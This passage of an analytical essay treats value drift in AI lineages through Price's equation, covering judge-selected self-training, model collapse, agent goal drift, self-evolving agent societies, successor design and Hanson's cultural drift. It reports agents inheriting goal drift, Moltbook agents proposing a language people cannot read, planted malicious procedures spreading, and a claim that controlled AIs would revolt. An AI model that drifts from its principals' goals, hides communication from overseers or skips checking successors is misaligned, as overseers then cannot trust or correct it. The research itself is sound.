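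Critics who expect self-maintaining AI systems to go on evolving argue that such a system would consist of many parts that wear out and need replacing. Some of these slightly different parts and programs, they argue, would be better at getting reproduced, so selection could act inside a single system, even one without rivals. Yudkowsky's quantitative question is a strong reply, because an advantage above zero isn't enough. The difference also has to be heritable, and a worn chip does not pass its wear on to a replacement that a factory builds from a stored design. The critics have a better case when the system revises its own designs in response to what works, because those revisions are heritable and no checksum would reject them.

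Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply to the first two objections that an institution could restart the original stored mind whenever a difficult case arose and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also consult several copies, give each the arguments in a different order, and treat disagreement as a warning. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider unsettling arguments at all, or halt technological change so that no unfamiliar cases arose. These measures rely on supervision and resets, which go well beyond error correction. They accept that the facts a freshly restarted mind had to learn might still lead it astray, and that whether a new judgement counts as drift or as a sensible response to new information depends on the goal. They conclude that an institution could probably eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to, but admit that they can't identify and exclude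 every source.

Error correction therefore rules out mutation in storage and copying, as long as faults are independent and somebody maintains the hardware. In the model of one lineage, it removes the part of the bias and noise that comes from damaged files. It doesn't affect the part that comes from learning:

| Change | Does error correction prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A bit flips in the stored weights | Yes |
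| A file is damaged during copying | Yes |
| Further training weakens a value | No, the new weights are what the training program was meant to save |
| A system's notes distort an instruction | No, the computer stores the distorted note exactly |
| A concept in the goal acquires a new meaning | No, the stored words are unchanged |

Comparing a retrained model with its predecessor would not help much either, because training may change almost every parameter, and a checksum can't distinguish the changes developers wanted from unwanted ones. Once they save the new version, error correction preserves its weakened values as reliably as it preserved the original ones.

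## Change through learning, self-training and successor design

A lineage's values can change even if computers copy its files perfectly, because a system can learn from new experience, train on its own output or design a successor. In Price's terms, this is transmission bias. Unlike mutation, learning and design respond to influences such as training examples, the text a system reads or the aims of whoever designs the next version, so the bias can keep a steady direction, towards better or worse values.

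### Training on answers that a judge picks

Models increasingly write their own training data, and other models often choose the best of it. A five-week project in 2026 measured how a value changes in such a loop. It used two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, with about four and seven billion parameters. The experimenter first fine-tuned copies of them to have a particular value, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency towards insecure code. Each round then went as follows:

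1. The model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred.
3. The model trained on the kept answers.
4. The experimenter measured the value again on prompts that were not part of the training.

For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was a score from 0 to 1 that the original model gave the trained model's answers to three fixed questions about its coding habits. The experimenter also varied the judge and the source of the candidate and alternative answers.

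Two measurements in each round turned out to matter. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Together they estimate how far the kept answers differ from the whole pool:

$$\bar z_{\text{kept}} - \bar z_{\text{all}} \approx \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

The left side is exactly the selection term of Price's equation if a kept answer has a fitness of 1 and a discarded one has a fitness of 0. Animal breeders use the same formula with a third factor that measures how strict the selection is. This factor is about 0.95 when the best two of six answers are kept and the judge's scores follow a bell curve, so leaving it out changes the result only slightly.

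Suppose half of the candidates choose the risky gamble, which gives a spread of 0.5, and agreement is 0.3. About 65% of the kept answers are then risky. If the model learns to match the kept answers and agreement stays the same, the share rises to 79% in the next round, then 91%, then almost 100%. The steps shrink because the judge has fewer differences to select on as the candidates become more alike.

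The real runs behaved in much this way, changing most in the first rounds and then levelling off. Across 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the difference between kept and total candidates (R² = 0.80). The table compares the project's forecasts of the value with the assumption that nothing would change.

| Forecast | Average error | Error if no change is assumed |
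|---|---|---|
| Next round, from the answers the judge kept | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| One round ahead, from first-round figures | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| Four rounds ahead, from first-round figures | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| Final value, from first-round figures | 0.118 | 0.431 |

A forecast of no change is easy to beat in an experiment designed to move the value. Still, an error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small for a forecast that uses only the first round. With noise added, the forecast also produced runs about as irregular as the real ones, changing direction 1.22 times on average compared with 1.20.

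Most of the remaining error arose because the agreement between the judge's preferences and the value changed during training. The two may match closely in one set of candidates and hardly at all in another, and training keeps changing the candidates. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, this alone made some values rise and others fall. A loop can thus have a strong direction in each run that nobody could have predicted.

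The experiment shows that selection can continue inside a single lineage that has no rivals, because candidate answers compete for places in the training data and a judge picks among them. It therefore doesn't show what happens when all selection stops. Seen from outside the lineage, this internal selection is part of its transmission bias. If systems still trained on answers picked by a judge in a world after competition, whether their values were preserved or changed would depend on the judge.

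An experimenter can intervene by changing either the spread of the answers or the judge's preference among them. When one pool of answers had become nearly uniform, adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the judge could again shift a value that had been stuck. In another run, the share of risky answers was close to its maximum, and it fell after the experimenter switched to a judge that always favoured the least risky answer. Each result comes from a single experiment. The project covered only short loops and one kind of training, and a model's description of its coding habits may not match the code it writes.

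### Training on output that nobody picks

A model can also train on its predecessor's output without any judge. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which chains of such models sometimes collapse towards the most likely outputs and lose the rare ones. Researchers call this model collapse.

The simplest example needs only a bell curve. Suppose a model consists of an average and a variance. In each generation it produces $N$ numbers, and the next model takes its average and variance from them. A sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one, so the variance comes out slightly too small. On average

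$$v_{\text{next}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)v$$

Drift reduces diversity by the same factor in the Wright–Fisher model, and the average also moves at random. The table shows the result after 100 generations with $N = 100$. In the second row, each number has a 10% chance of coming from the original bell curve instead of the latest model.

| Training data | Variance left | Typical shift of the average, in original standard deviations |
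|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 37% | 0.80 |
| One tenth from the original source | 95% | 0.22 |

The model's variety shrinks while its average drifts. A small amount of original data prevents most of both changes, as a correction strength of $k = 0.1$ does in the model of one lineage. This works only as long as somebody preserves the original data and keeps using it.

Larger samples would also slow this kind of collapse, since the loss per generation is $1/N$, but they wouldn't help against a bias in how the model generates text. For example, developers often run models at settings that favour likely words. If these settings made the output's standard deviation 5% smaller than the model's in every generation, less than 1% of the variance would remain after 50 generations, whatever the sample size.

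A collapsing model would lose rare forms of misbehaviour along with good responses to unusual situations, so it could become more predictable but less prepared for those situations.

### Texts passed from model to model

Perez and colleagues ran an experiment on transmission without any training. They used a method that Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932, in which each person in a chain retells what the previous person said. Here, a language model received a text written by a person and passed its output to a fresh instance of the same model, and so on for 50 generations. The experiment covered 20 starting texts with five runs for each, three kinds of instruction (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it) and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.

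The researchers measured how toxic, how positive, how difficult and how long the texts were. After many retellings, these properties often had a significantly different distribution from the one after the first retelling, so a test of a single step would have missed much of the change. To find out whether chains converged, the researchers fitted a line to the results:

$$z_{\text{final}} = I + s\,z_{\text{initial}}$$

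Differences between the starting texts survive if the slope $s$ is close to 1, but if it is close to 0, every chain ends at nearly the same value, which researchers who study human culture call an attractor. A text that starts at the attractor, $I/(1-s)$, keeps the same value. With $I = 0.08$ and $s = 0.2$, for example, the attractor is 0.1, and a text that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.2, while one that starts at 0 ends at 0.08. A weak pull is enough to produce this result, since removing about 3% of the remaining distance to the attractor in each generation leaves about a fifth of it after 50 generations.

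The chains did converge, to a degree that depended on the conditions. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than restrictive ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. Fine-tuning could move an attractor or change its strength. These models are old, so we can infer little about current systems from the positions of their attractors. The direction varied even among older models. Perez and colleagues cite one study in which chains of models had human-like biases, including gender stereotypes, and another in which they had a strong bias towards factual information, unlike people.

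Departures from an attractor shrink, which looks like correction, but the attractor's position depends on the model and the instructions, and it may be one that nobody chose. If a system repeatedly rewrites its notes about what its users want, and the rewriting has a strong attractor, the notes will eventually reflect the model's habits more than the users' original wishes. The same process would weaken a harmful instruction that somebody had slipped into the notes.

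### Goals in long-running agents

An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, usually with tools. Its weights stay fixed during the task, but each step depends on a growing record of what it has done.

*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of such agents, defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to its own. All the agents tested drifted more when tasks required them to adapt over a long time under adversarial pressure. Further tests suggested that one cause was the agents' tendency to continue patterns in the record, which strengthened as the record grew. An agent that had spent many steps on a temporary goal was therefore liable to carry on with it. This change resembles decay because the original goal lost influence as the record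 grew, but the competing goal gave the change a direction.

Newer agents resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them a record of a weaker agent drifting, they often drifted too and did not return to the original goal.

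In terms of the one-lineage model, these agents added little bias of their own but also had little correction strength, so they preserved the departure they received. If this holds more widely, replacing an unreliable agent with a steadier one mid-task could make an earlier departure last longer. Replacing the model corrects a lineage only if the record is also replaced or checked.

Resistance to drift also has a downside when the goal is bad. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents currently can't pursue a goal consistently over long records, which limits the risk from deception and manipulation. Improving their resistance would remove that protection.

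### The self-evolution trilemma

Self-evolving agents go further, because they update something that affects their later behaviour, such as their weights, memory or a library of reusable procedures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that a society of such agents can't have all three of the following properties:

- **Continuous self-evolution.** The agents keep learning from their interactions.
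- **Complete isolation.** They receive no human feedback or other outside correction.
- **Safety invariance.** They remain as safe as they were at the start.

To define safety, the paper imagines an ideal distribution of outputs, $\pi^*$, which gives every possible text the probability it should have by human standards. Almost all of its probability lies in a set of safe texts. The system's own distribution in round $t$ is $P_t$, and the distance between the two is

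$$D(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes large if the system rarely produces texts that the ideal produces often. The argument for growing divergence has four steps:

1. In each round the agents generate $N$ texts, possibly filter them by a rule of their own, and retrain on the result. Since they are isolated, their next state depends only on their current state.
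2. A theorem called the data processing inequality then implies that the system's information about $\pi^*$ can never increase.
3. A safe response that has become rare may be missing from a whole batch, like the rare words in the simulated text ecosystems described earlier.
4. If neither the response nor anything similar appears in the batch, its probability falls in that round by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder.

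Safe responses that have become rare will then tend to become even rarer. Their probability may shift to unsafe responses or to a narrow set of safe ones, and the divergence grows in either case.

#### What the argument assumes

The second step doesn't prove "impossible", because information that can't increase may still stay constant, as it does if the agents make exact copies of themselves. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth step, which Wang and colleagues assume rather than derive. That step would fail if practising one disposition maintained another. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that dispositions can be linked across quite different subjects, but they don't show that the links are strong enough to preserve unpractised behaviour.

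Simple resampling alone does not produce the decline either, because drift leaves a response's expected frequency unchanged. Rare responses will probably disappear eventually, whether they are safe or harmful, but the divergence penalises only the loss of responses the ideal would produce.

The framework also requires every agent to retrain in every round. If the society instead kept one member frozen and used it to filter the training data, it would still be isolated, since the frozen member is part of it, but it would have a permanent internal reference. The filter would be imperfect, because a fixed judge can agree with a value less closely as the candidates change, as happened in the project with the two small models. But it would make steady decay much less certain. Wang and colleagues state their formal result more cautiously than their abstract, describing decay as a typical outcome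 once training has begun to concentrate on fewer kinds of text.

#### The evidence from agent societies

Wang and colleagues looked for real examples on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote doctrine. In another thread, agents added details to a discussion of destroying human civilisation, and some of them called it academic exploration. One agent repeatedly gave the same irrelevant compliment. Several agents took up a proposal for a compressed language that people would find hard to read.

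These cases show that agents often go along with one another, but they are weak evidence for the trilemma. The researchers chose them for illustration and did not count how often agents objected. The agents may also have been playing when they invented a religion together. After one agent posted a secret access key, others warned against using it and advised replacing it, much as a careful person would, though the researchers criticise them for joining in the joke. Moltbook was also not fully isolated, since people set up the agents and can instruct them.

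A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Researchers built two isolated systems from Qwen3-8B and ran each for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. After every round, the researchers tested whether adversarial text could make the agents obey 50 harmful requests, and how truthfully the agents answered 817 questions.

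Both systems deteriorated. In the trained system, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The system with a memory lost its resistance to attack more slowly than the trained system but lost its truthfulness faster, possibly because the summaries repeated and reinforced factual mistakes.

Safety declined, but the cause is uncertain. The starting score of 3.6 means that the attacks already worked quite well, so there was limited safety left to lose. The experiment also had no comparison group that trained equally long with outside correction. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so the decline may come from further training in general rather than from isolation.

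### Drift without an attacker

There is little evidence about long periods of self-evolution. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked safety over extended evolution. By October 2026 the literature was much larger. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, and they treat drift without an attacker as a possibility that still needs testing.

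Many of the clearest results involve an attacker. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, agents learned reusable procedures from their tasks and then faced attacks in a fresh session. The attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time if none of the earlier tasks had been malicious, 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine. In another, researchers planted eight malicious procedures in an agent's library. The agents imitated them when writing new procedures, and depending on the model, the library ended up with five to nine times as many malicious procedures as the researchers had planted. Imitation can thus multiply a harmful variant much as reproduction does, though the researchers had to supply the variant in this case.

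There are also signs that agents change without an attacker. Chen and colleagues cite work in which experience from harmless tasks made web-browsing and embodied agents less safe. In a test of twelve models on 1,600 tasks, agents decided which claims from a conversation to store in memory. They failed a later task in 71.9% of the cases where they had stored something and 45.0% of those where they had not. Storing claims may not explain all of the difference, because the agents may have chosen to store them in conversations that were already harder.

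The survey explains how drift could arise from success alone. An agent keeps an update because it helped with one task, which is no evidence that the update is safe elsewhere. A shortcut that was acceptable in a test environment may become a general procedure. If the agent stores only its successes, it loses the record of correct refusals, cancelled tasks and near misses. The scoring can change too. In one system the evaluator develops along with the agent, so a rising score does not necessarily mean that the agent has improved by any fixed standard.

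To test whether such drift occurs, Chen and colleagues propose letting agents evolve on ordinary tasks with no malicious input. After each period, the agents would answer the same safety questions, and the researchers would compare the answers with the original ones. If 12 of 200 answers had changed, the distance from the original would be 6%, but the researchers would still have to check whether the changes were improvements. The current lack of evidence is partly due to a lack of such tests, so it doesn't support claims that self-evolving agents are stable or that they inevitably decay.

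### Successors that AI systems design

A system that designs its successor can change more in one generation than a self-training loop does in many. Harris models successor design as a one-way process, using a branching tree in place of a fitness landscape.

In the standard biological model, a table gives the chance that a parent of one type has offspring of another. A mutation from type A to type B is about as likely as the reverse. With a finite number of types, the population settles into a stable mix that does not depend on its starting mix. If selection stops, all types become equally common in the long run. A working trait then decays because only a tiny fraction of all possible genotypes produce it.

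On the tree, no program occurs twice. Harris calculates that a terabyte of memory could hold about $7 \times 10^{2{,}408{,}239{,}965{,}311}$ different programs, so a lineage never has to run out of new designs. He sees no reason to expect a stable mix of programs. Early changes can therefore permanently affect a lineage's character.

A careless program might design a careful successor, so a trait can return on the tree even though a program can't. Harris calls a trait heritable if every possible successor of a program with the trait also has it. The table uses invented numbers to show how much heritability matters when all programs receive equal computation and every lineage starts out careful.

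| How successors differ from their parents | Careful after 100 generations | Careful after 300 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% switch from careful to careless, and 1% switch back | 57% | 50% |
| 1% switch from careful to careless, and none switch back | 37% | 5% |
| None switch | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, carelessness is heritable and carefulness is not, so carefulness eventually disappears without any selection against it. In the third row, the programs pass on carefulness reliably, perhaps because they aim to. The tree is compatible with all three rows because the model does not specify which designs programs will favour.

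#### Locked copies

Selection on the tree acts on whole lineages more than on single programs. Harris measures a lineage's success by its long-run average growth factor per generation, which he calls the lineage exponent. Suppose people triple one program's computation and then hold its descendants at that level, while they double another lineage's computation every generation. The first lineage leads for one generation but soon has a negligible share of the total computation. Once every program receives equal computation, all lineage exponents are equal, and being good at designing successors no longer gives a program an advantage.

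Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model even with selection, but Harris proves that it converges to the best reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance, $\eta$, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only copies of itself, so a good design survives even if most of its other successors are worse.

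After competition ended, locking would instead preserve whatever traits each program had when it was locked, because nothing would favour the better designs. If every program receives equal computation, the share still unlocked after $t$ generations is $(1-\eta)^t$. If $\eta$ is 5%, more than half are locked after 14 generations and 99% after 90.

Suppose 5% of a careful unlocked program's successors are locked careful copies, 1% are careless, and 94% are careful and unlocked. A careful lineage is then five times as likely to be locked as to turn careless first, so about 83% of the programs end up permanently careful. Without locking, the 1% rate of careless successors would eventually eliminate carefulness. But if the programs started out deceptive and 1% of successors were honest, locking at the same 5% rate would leave about 83% of them permanently deceptive.

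Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out a great deal. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances, merge their code or change how they design successors in response to what others do. Real developers can also return to an old version and build on it, which the tree can represent only as a new program that happens to match an earlier one. A locked program must also not learn, because if it keeps notes that change its behaviour, its values can change even though every successor receives the same code.

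## Selection between groups and selection inside them

If AI systems stopped competing with one another, the parts of each system could still compete. A large system may run thousands of sub-agents, separate instances that each work on part of a task, and copy the ones that report the best results. Sub-agents that are good at getting copied then spread, whether or not they serve the system's aims. Competition between systems tends to limit this, because a system full of self-serving sub-agents loses to a better organised one.

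Biologists describe such cases as selection at different levels, and Price's equation can separate the levels. Suppose that a population consists of groups of equal size and that the members of each group copy themselves exactly. The transmission term, which covers everything that changes inside a group, then becomes a selection term of its own:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W,Z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}\big(\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{inside}}(w,z)\big)}{\bar w}$$

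Here $Z$ is a group's average trait and $W$ is the average number of copies its members leave. The term with $W$ and $Z$ is selection between groups. The other term is selection inside groups, which is the covariance of fitness and trait within each group, averaged over all groups. If every group has the same $W$, only selection inside groups remains.

### A selfish stretch of chromosome in mice

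Some house mice carry an unusual version of part of a chromosome, called the t haplotype. A male normally passes each of his two versions of a chromosome to half of his young, but a male with one normal version and one t haplotype passes on the t haplotype to 90% or more. This happens because the sperm that carry it impair those that don't. With many variants of the t haplotype, embryos that inherit it from both parents die. In this example, the mouse is the group and its two versions of the chromosome are the members.

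Suppose mice pair at random, male carriers pass the t haplotype to 90% of their young, and female carriers pass it to 50%. If 1% of mice carry it at the start, the share of carriers grows by about 40% per generation at first, passes one half after 17 generations and settles at two thirds. From then on, competition among sperm raises the t haplotype's share of all copies of the chromosome from 33% to 47% each generation, and embryo deaths bring it back to 33%. A fifth of all embryos die, with no benefit to the mice.

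Wild mice carry the t haplotype much less often than this, and competition between males is probably one reason. Females often mate with several males, and a carrier does badly in such a contest because he has disabled many of his own sperm. If carriers father a fraction $r$ of the young that other males father, a rare t haplotype multiplies in each generation by

$$0.5 + 0.9r$$

The harmful element spreads if $r$ is above about 0.56 and disappears if $r$ is below that. With $r = 0.5$, its frequency falls by 5% a generation. If every female mated with only one male, $r$ would be 1 and the frequency would rise by 40% a generation. Ending the competition between males would therefore let the element spread without any new mutation. Selection also favours genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress such elements, because those genes are lost too when embryos die.

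### Hanson's argument about human culture

Robin Hanson thinks human societies have relaxed selection between groups in a similar way. In *Our Big Oops* he separates behaviour that one person can easily change, such as using a new tool, from features that a whole society shares, such as its norms. He thinks technology and business practice still evolve well because people try out new tools all the time. A norm is hard to vary alone because other people enforce it, and he thinks norms stay adaptive mainly when cultures with bad ones fail and their neighbours replace them. He compares this with biology, where the features that define a species are harder to evolve than those that vary within it.

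Whether selection can keep norms adaptive depends, in his account, on four conditions:

| Condition | Three hundred years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one elite world culture |
| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease destroyed cultures that went wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility take centuries to act |
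| Environmental change | Population doubled about once in a thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Internal drift | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who push for large cultural changes |

Hanson compares the situation to driving a car, which can stay on the road only if the speed, the bends and the delay in steering are within limits. These conditions have all worsened for norms, partly because peace, health and wealth have removed most of the selection on them.

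In Hanson's account, some norms then drift at random away from what used to work, which corresponds to the noise in the earlier model of one lineage. Others, corresponding to the bias in that model, revert to the human nature that selection between cultures had moved people away from. He suggests that farming societies needed more self-control, work, religion and children than foragers did, and that rich societies are becoming more like foragers again. Ji and colleagues found models returning to their pre-training behaviour, which is a possible parallel to this reversion.

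*Abstraction Worsens Drift* describes another source of noise. Modern people prefer general principles to specific rituals because specific rules go out of date quickly in a changing world. But a child has to infer a principle from what other people do, and different children infer slightly different ones. These errors partly cancel when everyone learns from many independent examples, but much less when millions of people learn from the same few films and songs.

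Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. The world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two, and in most rich countries it is now too low to keep the population steady. If this continues, Hanson expects population and the economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, would take over. A group of one million would reach eight billion after 13 doublings, or 260 years, if it kept both its birth rate and its members throughout. Hanson himself expects the winners to build another rich, peaceful monoculture, which would then start to drift too.

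### Objections to Hanson

Critics object that a steady fall in fertility has a direction, so it isn't drift in the biological sense. Hanson accepts that most of what he calls drift isn't the kind of statistical fluctuation that changes gene frequencies. The dispute is mostly about the word, but the distinction affects predictions because random drift, unlike a transmission bias, would be very weak in a population of eight billion.

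Another objection is that selection on culture hasn't weakened but has moved to a lower level. An idea spreads if people adopt it, even if it doesn't help anyone to have children. Norms that favour long education and small families may spread very well from teachers to pupils and from rich countries to poor ones. They would resemble the t haplotype, which succeeds inside mice at the expense of mice. Hanson grants that people are still selected to copy elites, but thinks the marks of status that decide whom they copy are drifting too. One commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complains that he uses "adaptive" in several senses, because a culture's ability to spread is different from its effect on its members' number of descendants. This seems a fair criticism, and keeping the senses apart makes his argument clearer. He is worried about norms that spread well but leave the people who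 hold them with fewer descendants.

Some of the changes may also be improvements. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* points out that most people in 1500 would have been horrified by women voting or by gay people living openly, and asks why our horror at the year 2500 should count for more. *Moral Teleology*, a book about moral progress, argues that some social mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. If so, the bias in human culture would favour improvement, at least while the institutions behind it last. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't show that every maladaptive change is bad.

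*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as it should, and the losses Hanson names, such as innovation and liberal values, would matter only to people who already value them. Hanson agreed in the comments. He said that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent a Christian one from replacing it, and that he takes the outside view to show people that what they value is under threat. For AI systems, this means that adaptiveness is the wrong measure of whether their values have decayed, because a lineage can be excellent at surviving with values that nobody would have chosen.

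### What data on cultural change can show

Researchers often compare cultural change with the neutral copying model described earlier. First names in American birth records fit the model fairly well. A few names are very common, a great many are rare, and popular names replace one another at a fairly regular rate. This fit doesn't show that parents copy names at random, because if some parents prefer popular names and others avoid them, the two preferences can cancel in the totals and leave much the same distribution.

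Names are also an easy case, since one name works about as well as another. But a norm about family size directly affects how many children people have, so it can't be neutral in the biological sense.

Fertility has fallen in nearly every country since the 1960s, a pattern far too consistent for independent random drift. But the countries influenced one another, and according to Hanson they now share one elite culture. If he is right, there is only one case to observe, and drift alone could have produced the decline.

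The data also can't easily separate a drifting norm from a shared response to new conditions. When half of all children died young, parents needed four births to raise two children, so part of the decline in fertility is a sensible adjustment. Wealth and contraception also arrived in many places at around the same time. The Amish are some evidence for Hanson, because they live in a rich country and still have large families, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't force fertility down. Their case shows that norms matter, but it doesn't show that the majority's norms changed by drift.

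### Would AI systems share the problem?

Hanson thinks they could, because AI systems made in our image would get their norms from our culture. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he goes through the conditions again for human-level AI systems and for emulations of human brains:

- **Selection.** It would probably become much stronger. Digital minds can multiply faster than their economy grows, so their wages would fall to subsistence unless regulation prevented it, and poverty, disease and war could then destroy failing cultures. When a reader doubted that software could suffer from disease, Hanson pointed to computer viruses.
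- **Variety.** Cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but different groups might manage the transition to AI differently, which would create variety.
- **Drift.** He sees no reason why it should be slower than ours if they inherit our mixture of caution and admiration for activists.

Hanson thinks human control could make things worse. Digital minds that people effectively enslaved could not form cultures of their own, so civilisation as a whole would keep drifting until they revolted. He counts this as a neglected cost of AI safety work. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* gives a more hopeful account. People resist letting markets run more of human life but seem to mind less when markets run the world of AI, and Hanson thinks capitalism could select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. This would fail if people loved AI systems enough to protect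 them from markets, or feared them enough to force them to follow human culture.

One reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to do without people. This seems to me the weakest point in Hanson's proposal, which shows how AI cultures could sustain themselves but gives little reason to expect them to preserve anything people care about.

### Can values stop depending on competition?

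A post-competition world is possible only if values can become independent of competition, which people who write about AI call decoupling. This would happen if one system improved itself so fast that it took control with its goals fixed, or if many systems each learned to design successors that shared their values perfectly. If instead successors never exactly match their predecessors' values, competition keeps shaping values indefinitely.

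The basic argument for expecting competition to continue is that some values help their holders gain resources. An agent that likes hard work will outdo one that prefers leisure. The usual reply is that a far-sighted agent of either kind can work hard now and use what it gains to pursue its own values later. But this works only if the agent and every successor it builds keep those values for the whole period. An agent that is content for almost any successor to have power can skip checking its successors' values and take more risks.

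An example with invented numbers shows how the less careful lineage can win. A strict lineage checks every successor, never loses its values and grows by 8% per generation. A lax one grows by 10%, but 1% of its members switch to other values in each generation and never switch back. After 100 generations, only 37% of the lax lineage still has the original values. That 37% is about 2.3 times as large as the whole strict lineage, because it has grown by a factor of $1.10 \times 0.99 = 1.089$ per generation, compared with 1.08 for the strict lineage. If 3% switched in each generation, the strict lineage would have more members with the original values. Competition therefore favours some middle degree of strictness, which depends on how much checking slows growth.

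If competition ended and each lineage stayed the same size, the final values would depend heavily on which kind of lineage had become common beforehand.

There are several other arguments for decoupling, and those who expect competition to continue have answered each of them:

| Argument for decoupling | Answer |
|---|---|
| A system could keep its goals in a separate component and change only the rest | Present systems are not built this way, and freezing a part labelled "goals" need not preserve what the system does |
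| Any goal can go with any level of ability | Such minds may be possible without being equally likely to arise, and some goals are harder to pass on |
| AI systems can copy themselves and monitor one another better than people can | The most powerful human societies are not the ones that control their members' beliefs most strictly |
| A system that doesn't protect its goals wastes resources | Wanting a wide range of successors to flourish is also a consistent goal, and an easier one to achieve |
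| Systems with a more accurate picture of the world have fewer reasons to change their values | Rivals that stop at a good enough picture can grab resources sooner |
| A single dominant system can suppress all rivals | Its parts would still compete |

Critics of this position say it overstates how many resources checking takes. A civilisation that uses the energy of whole stars could check a successor ten times over with a tiny share of that energy, and it would need to work out the theory behind the checks only once. Defenders reply that checking gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligence could surely verify a mind of human size, but verifying one as capable as itself may remain hard. Nobody knows which side is right. If the critics are right, competition would affect values mainly in an early period, before checking became easy.

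#### Competition inside a singleton

The most important claim here is that a singleton, a single dominant system, would still be subject to selection. On this view, a singleton that suppressed all internal competition would risk rotting and eventually being destroyed.

Suppose that 1% of a singleton's sub-agents put their own copying first and that the system copies them 5% more often than the rest. They would make up half of all sub-agents after about 94 generations. If checks removed 5% of them each generation, their share would slowly fall. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge calls the unchecked case "mind cancer".

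Animals hold cancer in check because almost all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of the others. Selection between bodies maintains these defences, since animals that die of cancer while young leave fewer descendants. In old age, when this selection is weak, cancer becomes common. A singleton has no rivals, so no selection between systems would maintain its defences against its own parts, and it would have to maintain them on purpose.

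The warning about rotting is harder to assess, because it is more of an assertion than an argument. By the argument about digital storage, a singleton could store its values exactly, so they need not decay just because it has no competitors. Its judgement about new situations might still get worse if no part of it were allowed to disagree. Internal competition could supply that disagreement but would also give self-serving parts an opportunity, so a singleton would have to balance the benefit against the risk.

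Millidge points out that a message to the nearest stars takes years, so a system that wanted to settle there would have to send a successor and trust it. The rate at which such successors diverge would also limit how large a region could share one set of values.

### Does competition also sustain good values?

Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, examines ways in which good values might be at an inherent disadvantage in competition. Millidge argues that it is too simple to expect, as many people do, that competition will destroy whatever doesn't help an agent spread. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet they have not converged on a single best species. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, all the others gain an advantage by countering it.

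He also argues that competition produced the values we want to protect. A group that cooperates defeats individuals who fight alone, so selection favoured affection, loyalty and fairness, as well as anger at people who cheat. He expects values to drift where competition weakens, and he doesn't expect to like the result, because most changes to a working arrangement are bad.

Competition has this effect only under certain conditions, and AI systems might not meet them:

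| Condition | Why cooperation needs it | What could change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system may become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides benefit | Systems with single, opposed goals have little to trade |
| Cheating is possible | Many of our values exist to prevent it | Systems that read one another's internal states may rule it out |
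| Memory and repeated dealings | A bad reputation does harm | Longer memories would strengthen this |
| Communication | Partners have to reach agreements | Systems could exchange information far faster than people |
| Limited computation | Simple rules such as "don't steal" replace case-by-case calculation | A powerful system could work out each time whether stealing pays |

If one system dominated after competition ended, the condition about equal power would no longer hold, and Millidge accepts that the system's values could then be almost anything. A lasting agreement among several systems might preserve most of the conditions, because the systems could still trade with one another and punish cheating.

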